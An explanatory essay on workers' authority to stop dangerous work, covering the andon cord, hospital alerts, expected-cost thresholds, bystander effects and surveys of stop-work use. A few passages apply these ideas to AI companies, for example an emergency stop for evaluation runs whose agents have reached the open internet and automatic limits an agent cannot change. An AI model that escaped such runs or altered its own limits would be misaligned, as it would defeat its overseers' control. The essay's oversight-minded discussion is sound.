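By 1986 the new plant was about 40 per cent more productive than the average factory run by GM, Ford or Chrysler, and its cars were among the best in the industry. Absenteeism fell to around 3 per cent.

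NUMMI's results cannot be credited to the cord alone. The plant also promised to avoid layoffs, organised workers into small teams, put applicants through three days of tests and interviews, and had workers design their own job routines with a stopwatch. The promise about layoffs probably made workers more willing to pull the cord, since exposing a flaw in a job was less likely to lead to a layoff. Shook considers the cord the best example of how the plant's culture changed, but the evidence does not separate its effect from those of the other practices.

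Convis estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and that the line stopped for about 30 minutes per shift. With two shifts, that is around 50 pulls per shift. If the pulls caused all the lost time, each one stopped the line for an average of 36 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds in the illustrative example. At $10,000 a minute, a missed defect would have to cost $6,000 to justify the average pull, a high figure for a defect such as a crooked bolt.

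Stopping the line was probably more worthwhile than the break-even formula implies. NUMMI was running at less than 60 per cent of its capacity in 1988 because its cars sold slowly, so losing a minute of production mattered little. The formula also leaves out the repeat defects that a team prevents by finding the cause of the first one. Convis said that the number of pulls and the time lost to stops both fell gradually, which he took as a measure of improving quality.

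Bob Silva, a team leader and member of the union's opposition group, gave a less flattering explanation for why the cord rarely stopped the line. He told Adler that group leaders, the first level of management, would run over and pull the cord again to keep the line going, sometimes without finding out what was wrong. Silva suspected that higher-level managers were calculating who caused the downtime and putting pressure on the group leaders.

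Adler's later interviews suggested this problem was temporary, but his 1996 paper still says that group leaders sometimes did it when production was under pressure. A falling number of pulls could therefore mean fewer defects or more workers keeping quiet about them. At NUMMI, fewer defects were probably the main reason, because outside ratings of its cars stayed high. In 1995 the research firm J. D. Power ranked one of them the best-built car in North America.

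### Plants where pulling the cord was a fault

At an assembly plant near Detroit in 1995, Shook watched a worker attach the wrong part to a car, a serious mistake that the worker noticed only after the car had moved on. The nearest way to call for help was a red button about 30 paces away. Pressing it would have shut down the entire line at once and brought a supervisor, who would probably have made the experience unpleasant. The worker did nothing, and the car went on with the wrong part.

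This worker could use the button to stop the line, but not to ask for help without stopping everyone, so admitting even a small mistake meant disrupting the whole line.

The signboard can also discourage workers from pulling the cord, because it shows everyone which station has a problem. Parker and Slaughter (1989), union-minded critics of the Toyota system, argue that managers welcome pulls while setting up a new line but blame the worker once it is running at full speed. NUMMI's rules allowed managers to warn, suspend or dismiss workers who failed to keep up satisfactory production.

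Parker and Slaughter describe a woman at a Mazda plant who had a bad day and pulled the cord several times. The next day, several managers came to watch her and set up a video camera. She tried to catch up without pulling the cord, followed a car too far past her station, fell off a two-foot platform and injured her ankle. Managers told her it was her own fault for not pulling the cord. The story comes from a co-worker and doesn't include Mazda's side, but anyone who heard it would have learned to be careful about pulling the cord.

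They complain more broadly that managers use the signals to find out how hard they can push. If a station never calls for help, managers conclude that it has more workers or time than it needs. They speed up the line or remove a worker until the yellow lights appear, then fix the weakest jobs and start again. Adler is less worried about surveillance, at least at NUMMI, because workers there could watch managers as easily as managers could watch them, and they had a strong union. That defence is weaker in a plant without a strong union.

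Sometimes nobody is free to answer an andon call. In 2019 an employee at a West Virginia plant of Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled, wrote that team leaders were usually covering for missing workers and could not lead their teams. Even NUMMI expected team leaders to spend about 40 per cent of their time filling in on the line. Jeffrey Liker, an expert on Toyota, told Lean Blog that Ford created a team leader role at its Dearborn truck plant to answer andon calls, then abolished it after comparing the plant with a sister plant that had no such role.

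Graban, who writes Lean Blog, also read about 60 anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found repeated complaints that keeping the line running mattered more than quality. The sample is small, and people with complaints may be more likely to write reviews. At Toyota, by contrast, the chimes that follow a pull play almost continually, according to *Psychological Safety* (Graban, 2024). Graban argues that other companies can easily copy the cord but get little from it without the behaviour that goes with it.

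### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the andon cord for medical work. Its patient safety alert system requires employees who see something that could harm a patient to stop the activity and report the problem immediately (*Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, 2009). They can send the alert by phone or online.

Managers worried that constant alerts would paralyse the hospital. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, recalls the fear that "we would never get the line started again." Kaplan, the hospital's chief executive, insisted on going ahead. He decided that executives, rather than supervisors, would answer the alerts, and asked every member of the executive committee to drop what they were doing when one came in. This takes up executives' time, but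 a nurse who has just interrupted a senior doctor may need someone that powerful to answer the call.

Defects were harder to define in patient care than in a car factory, where a worker can compare a bolt with a written standard. A patient may get worse even when everyone has done the right thing.

Staff submitted the 50,000th alert in September 2014, and by the end of that year the hospital was averaging a record 879 a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. The hospital set a goal of 1,000 a month. Staff can also send an alert after a patient has been harmed, so these figures don't measure how many treatments were halted.

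Convis wanted fewer cord pulls at NUMMI, while Virginia Mason wanted more alerts. Both aims can make sense, because a hospital where people have been keeping quiet needs more reports first and can hope for fewer only once staff are reporting most of what they see. The hospital's record number of alerts is therefore better evidence of willingness to report than of patient safety.

The evidence on outcomes is much weaker. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota's book* reports that the hospital is one of 12 in the United States to have received 26 consecutive "A" grades for safety from the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals. But the grades cover the whole hospital, which has applied Toyota's methods to much more than its alerts.

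Other hospitals have earned the top grade without two decades of Toyota's methods. *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* lists three in the same health system as Virginia Mason that received an "A" while the system was still introducing Virginia Mason's approach elsewhere. Virginia Mason's experience is good evidence that professionals will use a stop signal thousands of times without bringing work to a standstill, but weak evidence that the signal itself made patients safer.

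### Small quality stops and rare safety halts

Toyota built the andon system mainly to catch defects, and it depends on frequent use. A worker who pulls the cord several times a week soon learns who responds, how quickly, and whether they are annoyed. The team leader usually finds out within a minute whether there was a real problem. Someone on an oil rig may go years without calling a stop, then have to call their first in a situation that is frightening, expensive and possibly ambiguous.

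The delay before the line stops is also better suited to defects than to dangers. A crooked bolt can wait 30 seconds, but a worker whose sleeve is caught in the conveyor needs an immediate emergency stop. Letting the team leader cancel the stop is reasonable for a bolt because a wrong decision usually means a repair later. With a suspected gas leak, the same rule would let one hurried supervisor overrule the person who smelled gas.

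An AI company could use a system like Toyota's for ordinary problems in a training run. An engineer who saw a suspicious reading would alert a named colleague, and the run would pause at the next saved copy of the model unless the colleague resolved the problem first. For an evaluation run in which AI agents have already reached the open internet, the company would need a button that stops the run immediately.

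## How much evidence a stop needs and what false stops cost

A worker who suspects a hazard usually has to decide whether to stop work when no one yet knows if the hazard is real. Waiting for proof prevents false stops, but an accident could happen in the meantime. One way to weigh these risks is to compare expected losses, multiplying each loss by its probability.

### The expected-cost rule

*Stop when: probability of harm × loss if the harm occurs > cost of stopping*

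The lowest probability that justifies a stop is the cost of stopping divided by the loss. Rearranging the same formula gives the break-even price for a defect on a car assembly line.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer whose presses jam when the ground shakes hard. A jam does $1,000 of damage, and shutting down in time costs $200 in lost work, so the printer should shut down whenever the chance of a jam is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, carrying on costs $300 on average, which is $100 more than stopping. At 10 per cent, it costs $100 on average, which is $100 less than stopping.

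If the printer stops every time the chance is 30 per cent, seven stops in ten will be false, but all ten will have been good decisions. A 2 per cent chance would be enough if shutting down cost only $20, but the printer would have to be 90 per cent sure if it cost $900.

Requiring stronger evidence can also cause far more missed stops than people might expect. Minson and colleagues simulated ten million earthquakes and compared warning thresholds for a user who suffers damage only in very strong shaking.

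| Chance of damaging shaking at which the user acts | Alerts that are false | Damaging earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so much of the damage comes from earthquakes that shake the ground harder than expected. A user of earthquake alerts who waits to be fairly sure before acting misses most of these. When the potential loss is 100 times the cost of acting, a 50 per cent threshold saves 28 per cent of the preventable losses, net of the cost of the alerts. A 5 per cent threshold saves 80 per cent, even though 79 per cent of the alerts are false.

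Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor at more than $250 million, so a 1 per cent chance of harm would justify a shutdown only if the harm would cost more than $25 billion. For this reason, they doubt that earthquake warnings are much use to nuclear plants.

The cost of stopping also includes any accidents that the stop might cause. Suppose a refinery leak could lead to a release costing $100 million, and an orderly shutdown costs $1 million. A 1 per cent chance of a release is enough to justify the shutdown. But if the only person present can only cut the power, and doing so has a 5 per cent chance of causing the same release, the expected cost of stopping rises by $5 million, and the chance of a release needed to justify it rises to 6 per cent.

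An expensive stop can make sense on incomplete evidence if the possible loss is large enough. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash and, as Perez points out, before investigators had determined a cause.

The offshore definition of imminent danger does not depend on what a stop would cost, so the same threshold applies to pausing a lift and halting a whole platform. A worker applying the expected-cost rule would pause a lift much more readily than halt a platform.

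Nobody on a rig can say exactly how likely a sling is to break, but it is often obvious that a break would be thousands of times worse than a short delay. A short stop can also replace a guess with a measurement. The crane crew that checked its load again lost a few minutes and found out what the load weighed.

### When many people can stop the work

Suppose each of 200 workers wrongly stops work with probability 0.001 a week, or about once in 19 years. The chance that none of them does so in a given week is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one false stop. With 1,000 workers, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

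Whether this matters depends mostly on how long the stops last. A thousand such workers would make about 52 false stops a year. These would take up 13 hours if each lasted 15 minutes, or 104 days if each lasted two days.

The weekly percentages assume that workers make mistakes independently, but a faulty gas detector can alarm everyone at once. If the errors of all 1,000 workers always coincided, a false stop would happen in only one week in a thousand, and everybody would call it together. A serious accident at another site may also make all the workers more nervous, and the 0.001 figure would then be too low for that week.

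Shared alarm also makes it harder to judge how strong the evidence is. Twenty people who read the same faulty gauge may seem to confirm one another when they are all relying on one reading.

### When nobody stops it

Suppose five people see a real hazard, and each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the work. The chance that all five do nothing is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, so somebody stops the work about 41 per cent of the time. Adding witnesses raises that figure slowly. Reaching 95 per cent would take 29 people, or five people who each had a 45 per cent chance of acting.

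This calculation also assumes that the five people decide independently. If either all five act or none does, the chance of a stop falls back to 10 per cent. Each person may also become less likely to act as the group grows.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had participants overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that 85 per cent of those who thought they alone could hear it went to help before the recording ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person could hear it and 31 per cent of those who thought four others could.

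The person in trouble would have been about equally likely to get help in each case, because the larger number of listeners almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance. If two listeners each help with probability 0.62, there is an 86 per cent chance that somebody helps. With five listeners who each help with probability 0.31, the chance is 84 per cent.

Economists study a similar situation in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers to give something up. In the standard solution, if a volunteer gives up a tenth of what each player gains, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 1 per cent with two players to about 6 per cent with five. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally confirm that each player becomes less likely to volunteer as the group grows, but typically do not find that the group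 as a whole does worse.

A group can be much less likely to report a hazard than a person alone when its members see each other doing nothing. *Bystander Apathy* describes another experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke entered a room where participants were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. If three people acted independently at that rate, at least one would report the smoke 98 per cent of the time, but someone did so in only 38 per cent of groups of three. Of participants who waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it. Participants presumably took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. A work crew could make the same mistake, with each member taking the others' silence to mean that the job is safe.

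Fear of embarrassment may be enough to produce this effect. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model a person who expects to feel good if others accept the intervention and bad if anyone disapproves. If disapproval feels twice as bad as acceptance feels good, the person will act as long as the chance of any disapproval is below one in three. If each onlooker has a 12 per cent chance of disapproving, that chance is 32 per cent with three onlookers and 40 per cent with four, so the person acts in front of three but not four, even though the hazard is the same.

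Witnesses are more likely to act when the danger is obvious. Ng and Clifton, who compiled 42 studies of bystanders, report that the bystander effect shrinks or reverses when a situation is clearly dangerous and the witnesses are competent to help. Perez cites research using security camera footage that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Reminders may also help. After the death on the Massachusetts subway escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is the response the campaign was meant to produce, though it is only one case.

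The expected-cost rule often requires a stop while the evidence is still weak, which is when bystanders are least likely to act.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that a group will act too often if any one member can act alone. In their model, several well-meaning people each estimate the value of an action, with some random error, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, most will probably realise it. But it will still happen if even one person overestimates its value badly enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

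In their example, the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and with four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

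The same argument applies to vetoes. One permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that every other member supports. Stop-work authority is also a veto, since any one person who holds it can halt the work. When the people who hold it disagree, the most pessimistic one decides, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the effect. People could share their information and reasoning first, although this takes time and may not end the disagreement. They could also hold themselves to a higher standard by asking what the action would be worth if everybody else had judged against it. In one version of the model, a sole decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of four people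 should act only if their estimate exceeds the size of a typical error. Or they could keep their own opinions and leave the decision to a vote, an existing institution or one designated person.

Online replies have challenged how widely the argument applies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent. This seems right, since people who understand their position can allow for it, as Bostrom and colleagues explain. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with the same access presumably thought that was wrong.

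The curse is much weaker when a stop is temporary and somebody reviews it. If one engineer can pause a project for an hour, the most pessimistic engineer controls only that hour. Suppose the pause costs $5,000, while wrongly cancelling the project would waste $10 million. A false stop every week would cost $260,000 a year, less than 3 per cent of one wrongful cancellation. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the problem is milder for actions that people can undo. One of their examples of a good response is the 1974 pause in which American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety.

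But the curse can return if each of 200 people can call a new pause as soon as the last one ends, because the work may never resume. Some temporary stops also do lasting damage. The US government's moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster was supposed to last six months. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permitting fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

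Restarts can have the same problem. If any one of several managers can order people back to work, the most optimistic manager decides when the hazard has passed. The offshore rule avoids this by naming one person to make that decision, although that person can still be wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues also warn that their principle would make things worse in a group already biased against acting alone, and the bystander experiments suggest that many work crews are. Telling a nervous worker in such a crew to give extra weight to colleagues' silence would be bad advice. A quick review after the stop corrects any error by the worker without making it harder to speak up.

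### Ways to limit false stops

Making the means of stopping hard to find is the crudest way to prevent false stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing that caught in an escalator. Other ways of preventing false stops do less to discourage people who have seen a real hazard.

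| Measure | Effect on false stops | Effect on missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| A short stop that lapses unless seniors extend it | Each one costs less, though people may call more | Fewer, but work may resume while the hazard remains |
| A second person's consent | Far fewer | More, especially when only one person can see the hazard |
| Penalties for bad faith | Fewer deliberate ones, with little effect on honest mistakes | More, if workers fear that managers will misjudge them |
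| An automatic stop at a measured limit | More or fewer, depending on the limit | Fewer for the hazards it measures |

A stop that expires automatically works well when the work is easy to resume and senior staff can investigate quickly. Its weakness is that work restarts if they do nothing. Perez similarly proposes that government orders to interrupt AI systems expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. By contrast, the grounding of the 737 MAX had no end date, and the aircraft flew again only after airlines had made the required corrections. An open-ended stop is the better default when the possible loss is enormous, but for a crane lift or an ordinary software test, it could cause a very long delay over a weak suspicion.

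Requiring a second person's consent reduces false stops, but it also makes people much less likely to stop for a real hazard. Suppose two people must independently decide to stop. If 200 workers each make a false stop with probability 0.001 a week, the requirement cuts the weekly chance of a false stop from 18 per cent to under 2 per cent. But if five people witness a real hazard and each acts on it with probability 0.1, the chance of a stop falls from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. In practice the first person would ask the second, which should make a needed stop more likely, but somebody still has to speak first. Consent makes most sense where a wrong stop could cause an accident, and in those cases the second person should know how to shut the system down. It adds little if both people are relying on the same instrument.

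Penalties work best against people who know there is no danger. In 1933, British trains carried a notice of a £5 penalty for misusing the alarm. Misuse is still an offence, and it still happens. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. The current offence covers anyone who sets off an alarm "without reasonable cause". Read literally, this could include a passenger who made an honest but foolish mistake, so a workplace rule that penalises only bad faith would be safer.

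Even a narrow rule can frighten people if managers apply it badly. In a version of Ng and Clifton's model where people learn from experience, those who see others condemned for intervening become less willing to intervene themselves. This result partly reflects their assumption, drawn from earlier research, that people learn faster from bad outcomes than from good ones. If workers also learn this way, one unfair punishment could undo the effect of thanking people many times.

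An automatic stop doesn't require anyone to have the courage to call it. It also lets a company choose in advance how many false stops to accept in return for fewer missed ones, as in the earthquake simulations. But it responds only to what the instruments measure, and a faulty sensor can cause a false stop or prevent a real one.

A written limit is much less reliable when people are left to enforce it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. With AI agents, a warning may come too late, because an agent can do damage in the seconds it takes someone to read the warning. The limit would have to trigger the stop automatically, through controls that the agent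 cannot change.

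## How often workers use the power, and why they hold back

Almost every school of safety research favours letting workers stop a dangerous job. But few researchers have studied what stopping a job is like for workers, as Havinga, Bancroft and Rae point out in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done* (2021). Most of the evidence comes from interviews, opinion surveys and companies' own figures. It suggests that people readily stop a routine job when somebody else can finish it, but often keep quiet when stopping means confronting a colleague.

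### Small stops in everyday work

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Some workers feared how others would respond if they stopped work, or disagreed with colleagues about how risky a task was. Experience, job security and whether workers expected others to find them credible also mattered. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping, and support from managers and teammates also helped.

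Weber and colleagues concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as on their willingness. That is plausible, but focus groups cannot show how often each obstacle prevents a stop. Participants may also be less frank about fear or broken rules in front of colleagues.

Havinga and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the gas industry study, watched people at work instead. Havinga spent three months at a water utility, and the findings on stopping work come mostly from riding along with six crews, totaling ten operators, who repaired leaks and burst pipes.

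These crews often stopped work, and one operator said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things." Operators who worked alone handed over some or all of the work to another crew on almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. They called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and moved on. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and new operators swapped advice about which jobs to hand over.

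But many of these stops had little to do with danger. Havinga and colleagues counted every case in which a crew chose not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so. These cases included repairs that would have run past the end of a shift and repairs that would have cut off customers' water around dinner time. The operators saw handing over a job as finding the best way to get it done. The study shows that stopping can be easy, but it doesn't measure how often crews stop dangerous work.

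The clearest safety stop involved a repair near a railway. An operator drove to the address, confirmed that the job was inside the rail corridor, and told the dispatchers and a supervisor that it needed a rail observer. The company's checklist for such work required one, though the operator never opened it. This was the only time Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop.

Crews also carried on when they could not meet other requirements. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. Some ticked the item anyway, and others left it blank or put a cross beside it. They saw no point in cancelling the job, because the next crew would have had the same tools and problem. A rule that work must stop unless every item is in place will rarely stop work if nobody can ever comply with it.

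Crews were also reluctant to stop when stopping would leave someone worse off. If they had already dug down to a pipe, leaving the hole open would endanger the public, and filling it in would mean the next crew had to dig it out again. They felt more pressure to finish when customers had no water. Crews at the most remote depot, who often heard what had happened to the jobs they handed over, talked most about the burden on colleagues.

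Havinga and colleagues recommend giving workers another way to get a job done, such as a specialised team that can take it over. They doubt that assertiveness training or a policy permitting stops will achieve as much. An AI company could try something similar by letting an engineer transfer a worrying evaluation run to a team with a more isolated computer system. The engineer would then have a third option besides letting the run continue or cancelling it.

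In 2015, Eric Bertolet, who managed safety for a group of contractors, told the human resources association SHRM that companies should use stop-work authority sparingly, as a last line of defence. He thought a company whose workers use it all the time has bigger safety problems.

That is right if workers keep stopping for the same missing guardrail, which the employer should have installed. It applies less well to the water utility, whose dispatchers relied on vague descriptions from the public and often could not know what a job required until somebody had seen it. They expected the first crew to hand some jobs back.

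### What the surveys found

In 2010 the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm, ran an anonymous online survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Its consultants described the results in EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011). Although 97 per cent of respondents said company policy allowed them to stop unsafe work, they stepped in on only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

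When workers stepped in, the other person carried on about a fifth of the time, and 52 per cent of the time the person later went back to the unsafe behaviour. If the 52 per cent refers only to people who had stopped at first, then out of every 100 unsafe acts that workers noticed, they challenged 39, stopped about 31 and permanently stopped about 15.

Safety+Health later reported that more than 60 per cent of the workers surveyed said they would not speak up. This seems to misread the original figure, which is a share of unsafe acts and conditions rather than of workers. That figure could mean that most workers speak up occasionally, or that a minority speak up nearly every time.

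Asked why they usually stayed quiet, 24.6 per cent of survey respondents said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8 per cent said speaking up would make no difference. The consultants who ran the survey wrote that respondents did not blame supervisors for discouraging them. Safety+Health also attributed the silence to fear of retribution, based on comments by Michael Allen, one of the consultants, but the original results give this explanation little support.

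Fear of punishment could still have been one reason workers held back. The two published answers cover only about 44 per cent of respondents, and the consultants did not list the other answers. The survey also asked specifically about seeing another person do something unsafe, which probably made people think of a workmate without safety glasses. A worker who wants to halt an operation that a manager is anxious to finish has more reason to fear punishment.

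The consultants concluded that employees need better skills for these conversations, and their firm sells that kind of training. They assumed that people who expected anger had experienced it before. That may be true, since respondents reported angry reactions to 16 per cent of interventions and defensive ones to 27 per cent. But some of those who stayed quiet may have expected anger without ever having tried to intervene.

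In another survey, by the consultancy Antea Group, 52 per cent of employees said they would probably not feel obliged to intervene if they saw an unsafe act. According to Material Handling & Logistics' *Why do Employees Keep Quiet about Safety Concerns* (2015), only 55 per cent felt comfortable pointing out unsafe behaviour to both peers and superiors. Yet 64 per cent said they would appreciate being told when they act unsafely themselves, so many workers apparently withhold warnings that the other person would welcome.

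These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Phillip Ragain, another of the RAD consultants, that most people do regard intervening as a basic personal responsibility. ISHN's *Hardwired inhibitions* (2019) describes the talk in which he said this. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, because people can believe that everybody should speak up and still feel that how a particular stranger uses a ladder is none of their business.

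In *Self-reported exposure to hazards and mitigation strategies*, Wingate, Scott and colleagues (2022) analysed answers to a federal government survey from 472 workers at onshore oil and gas sites in Colorado, North Dakota and Texas. The questions they analysed covered hazardous substances, training, company policies and protective equipment, but not stopping work, so the paper does not show how often workers use stop-work authority or why they hold back.

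The answers do show how far workers' behaviour can fall short of a rule. Among employees of servicing companies, which maintain and repair wells, 67 per cent said their employer required hearing protection for some tasks, but only 30 per cent said they always wore it when necessary. The real gap may be wider, because the 13 companies that agreed to take part may care more about safety than those that did not, and some workers may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

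### Counts of stops and refusals

A few companies have said how often their workers stop work. Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, told Safety+Health that its employees had stopped work at customers' well sites 50 times in one year because of process safety risks, such as a fire or a gas release. That was 84 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 27 stops in the earlier year. The company attributed the increase to a 2017 change in its safety processes. Cascade Environmental, a drilling and clean-up firm, reported an average of about 30 stops a year.

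Fifty is a small number for a company with tens of thousands of employees, though many of them never visit a well site and the figure leaves out stops for other reasons. Neither company said how many jobs its employees had worked on or how many hazards they had seen. Without one of those figures, nobody can tell whether the workers who made 50 stops caught most of the dangers or missed nearly all of them.

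The increase at Baker Hughes is also ambiguous, because more workers may have spoken up or supervisors may have started recording stops that were already happening. Rewards can affect the numbers too. Cascade gives employees "Cascade Coins" and recognition by email for using its programme well, which encourages them to stop work but also to report every pause.

Records of stops are probably incomplete at most companies, since even actual harm often goes unreported. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Nearly half of workplace harm goes unreported, safety charity reveals* describes a poll by the foundation in which workers said they did not report 49 per cent of the harm they experienced. Gallup conducted 147,000 interviews for the poll in 142 countries and territories. Many five-minute pauses that prevented an injury surely go unreported too.

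Governments have better records of formal refusals, because officials must investigate disputed ones. In 2013 the Canadian government proposed to narrow the legal definition of danger for federally regulated workplaces. It argued that more than 80 per cent of refusals over the previous ten years had turned out to involve no danger, even after appeals.

That does not mean that four in five worried workers were wrong, because officials saw a case only if the worker and the employer had failed to settle it themselves. If an employer agreed that a scaffold was unsafe and repaired it, the case never reached an official. The cases that did were more likely to be doubtful. Officials also judged them against a legal definition, and a refusal can fall short of that definition even when the worker had good reason to be cautious.

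And by the expected-cost rule, refusing can be worth the delay even if only one refusal in five identifies a real danger.

### Pilots who land anyway

Aviation has much better data, because aircraft record their own speed, height and rate of descent. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside the airline's limits at a set height above the runway, for example because it is too fast or too high for its distance from the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandoned the landing and went around in only 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

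Pilots often seem to make these landings because they think landing is safe enough. In a survey for the same project, pilots who had continued an unstable approach saw less risk in it than those who had gone around, and many pilots thought the limits were unrealistic. Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain most of the landings, since airlines commonly promise not to penalise pilots for going around. The crew also doesn't have to interrupt anybody else's work.

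Experience tends to confirm that opinion, because nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. Going around also burns fuel, delays the passengers and requires a manoeuvre that many airline pilots rarely perform outside a simulator.

These pilots had precise criteria, good instruments and extensive training, so they had more to base a decision on than a rig worker with a vague suspicion about a valve. But pilots are also under unusual pressure to finish the landing, since they can see the runway ahead and cannot simply pause. The 3 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often workers in other industries would stop.

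### Why people carry on

People often do not recognise the hazard. In the RAD survey, 59 per cent of respondents said that when they did something unsafe, it was usually because they did not realise it was unsafe. Another 11 per cent said someone was rushing them, and 10 per cent said they did not know the safe way to do the job. Only 8 per cent said they could not be bothered to make the extra effort.

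When somebody else did something unsafe, respondents were less generous, and 82 per cent blamed unwillingness to make the effort. People may well be too kind to themselves in surveys, but the size of the difference suggests that many also misjudge their colleagues, which could help to explain the angry reactions. A mechanic who has forgotten to isolate a machine from its power supply might welcome a reminder but will probably resent a lecture about carelessness.

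Hazards that cause harm slowly are especially easy to overlook. About half of the oil and gas workers who answered Wingate and colleagues' question were not concerned about contact with substances such as diesel exhaust, crude oil and drilling fluid. Some may have had good protection. But diesel exhaust can cause cancer years after exposure, and nothing happens on the day of exposure to make a worker think of stopping work.

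Workers who notice a hazard may doubt their own judgement. Furst, writing for IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, suggests that they may assume their colleagues know something they do not, or fear ridicule if they are wrong. They are likely to doubt themselves more when the person taking the risk has more experience. Bertolet has heard workers say they kept quiet because they were new to the job or the crew, or because colleagues told them things had always been done that way.

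Furst connects these doubts with the bystander effect, but the evidence for that effect comes mostly from experiments outside the workplace. Focus groups and rides with crews of one or two people could not test whether larger crews stop work less often. Surveys don't help much either, because few people would notice and report that other people's calm had influenced them.

There is more direct evidence that production pressure holds workers back. Construction Executive's *Frontline Leadership Under Pressure* reports a survey of more than 600 American construction supervisors, in which 45 per cent felt pressure to put deadlines ahead of safety. This matters because a supervisor is usually the first person to hear about a stop. Many of these supervisors also lacked clear procedures for their safety responsibilities, so they might not know what to do when a worker called a stop.

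Workers also feel the pressure. In a survey by Safe Work Australia, the national safety agency, just under half of workers said they would never accept risk-taking when the schedule was tight. But about 90 per cent said they did not accept dangerous behaviour merely because there had been no accidents. Labourers in construction and mining, along with factory process workers, appeared the most willing to accept risks and broken rules. The survey recorded what workers said about their attitudes and did not observe how they behaved on the job.

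Contractors' employees have additional reasons to hesitate, because stopping a job may upset the client as well as the boss. Michael Gentry, who managed safety at Cascade, told Safety+Health that clients who do not know the hazards of drilling can become impatient with stoppages. Job security, one of the influences Weber and colleagues identified, probably matters more to workers whose company could lose its next contract.

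The people in that position are often in the most danger. Wingate and colleagues cite a study which found that, in 2013, the death rate at American drilling and servicing contractors was more than four times the rate at the operators that hired them. These studies did not compare contractors with direct employees in the same situation, so they don't show that contractors stop work less often. But stop-work authority that worked well only for the operator's own staff would not protect most of the people at risk.

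Sometimes workers make a small adjustment instead of stopping. One of the water utility's crews was using older equipment to look for a blockage around a house, which could have damaged the pipes. A crew with newer equipment could have avoided the risky step. The operators considered handing over the job, then changed their plan to reduce the risk and carried on. This may have been sensible, and it was faster than waiting for another truck. But nobody would count it as a stop, and it gave the company no particular reason to replace the old equipment.

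Ragain argues that stop-work authority removes only one of these obstacles, the fear of formal punishment for insubordination or slowing production. That fear matters a lot where managers have dismissed people for stopping work. Elsewhere, a new policy may change little, because workers will still expect an argument with a colleague or think the danger is not serious enough to stop work.

### Whether stop-work programmes reduce injuries

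None of these studies shows that stop-work programmes reduce injuries, because none compared injuries at similar workplaces with and without a programme. Weber and colleagues examined reasons for stopping, Havinga and colleagues examined decisions, the RAD consultants asked people what they remembered doing, and Baker Hughes counted stops.

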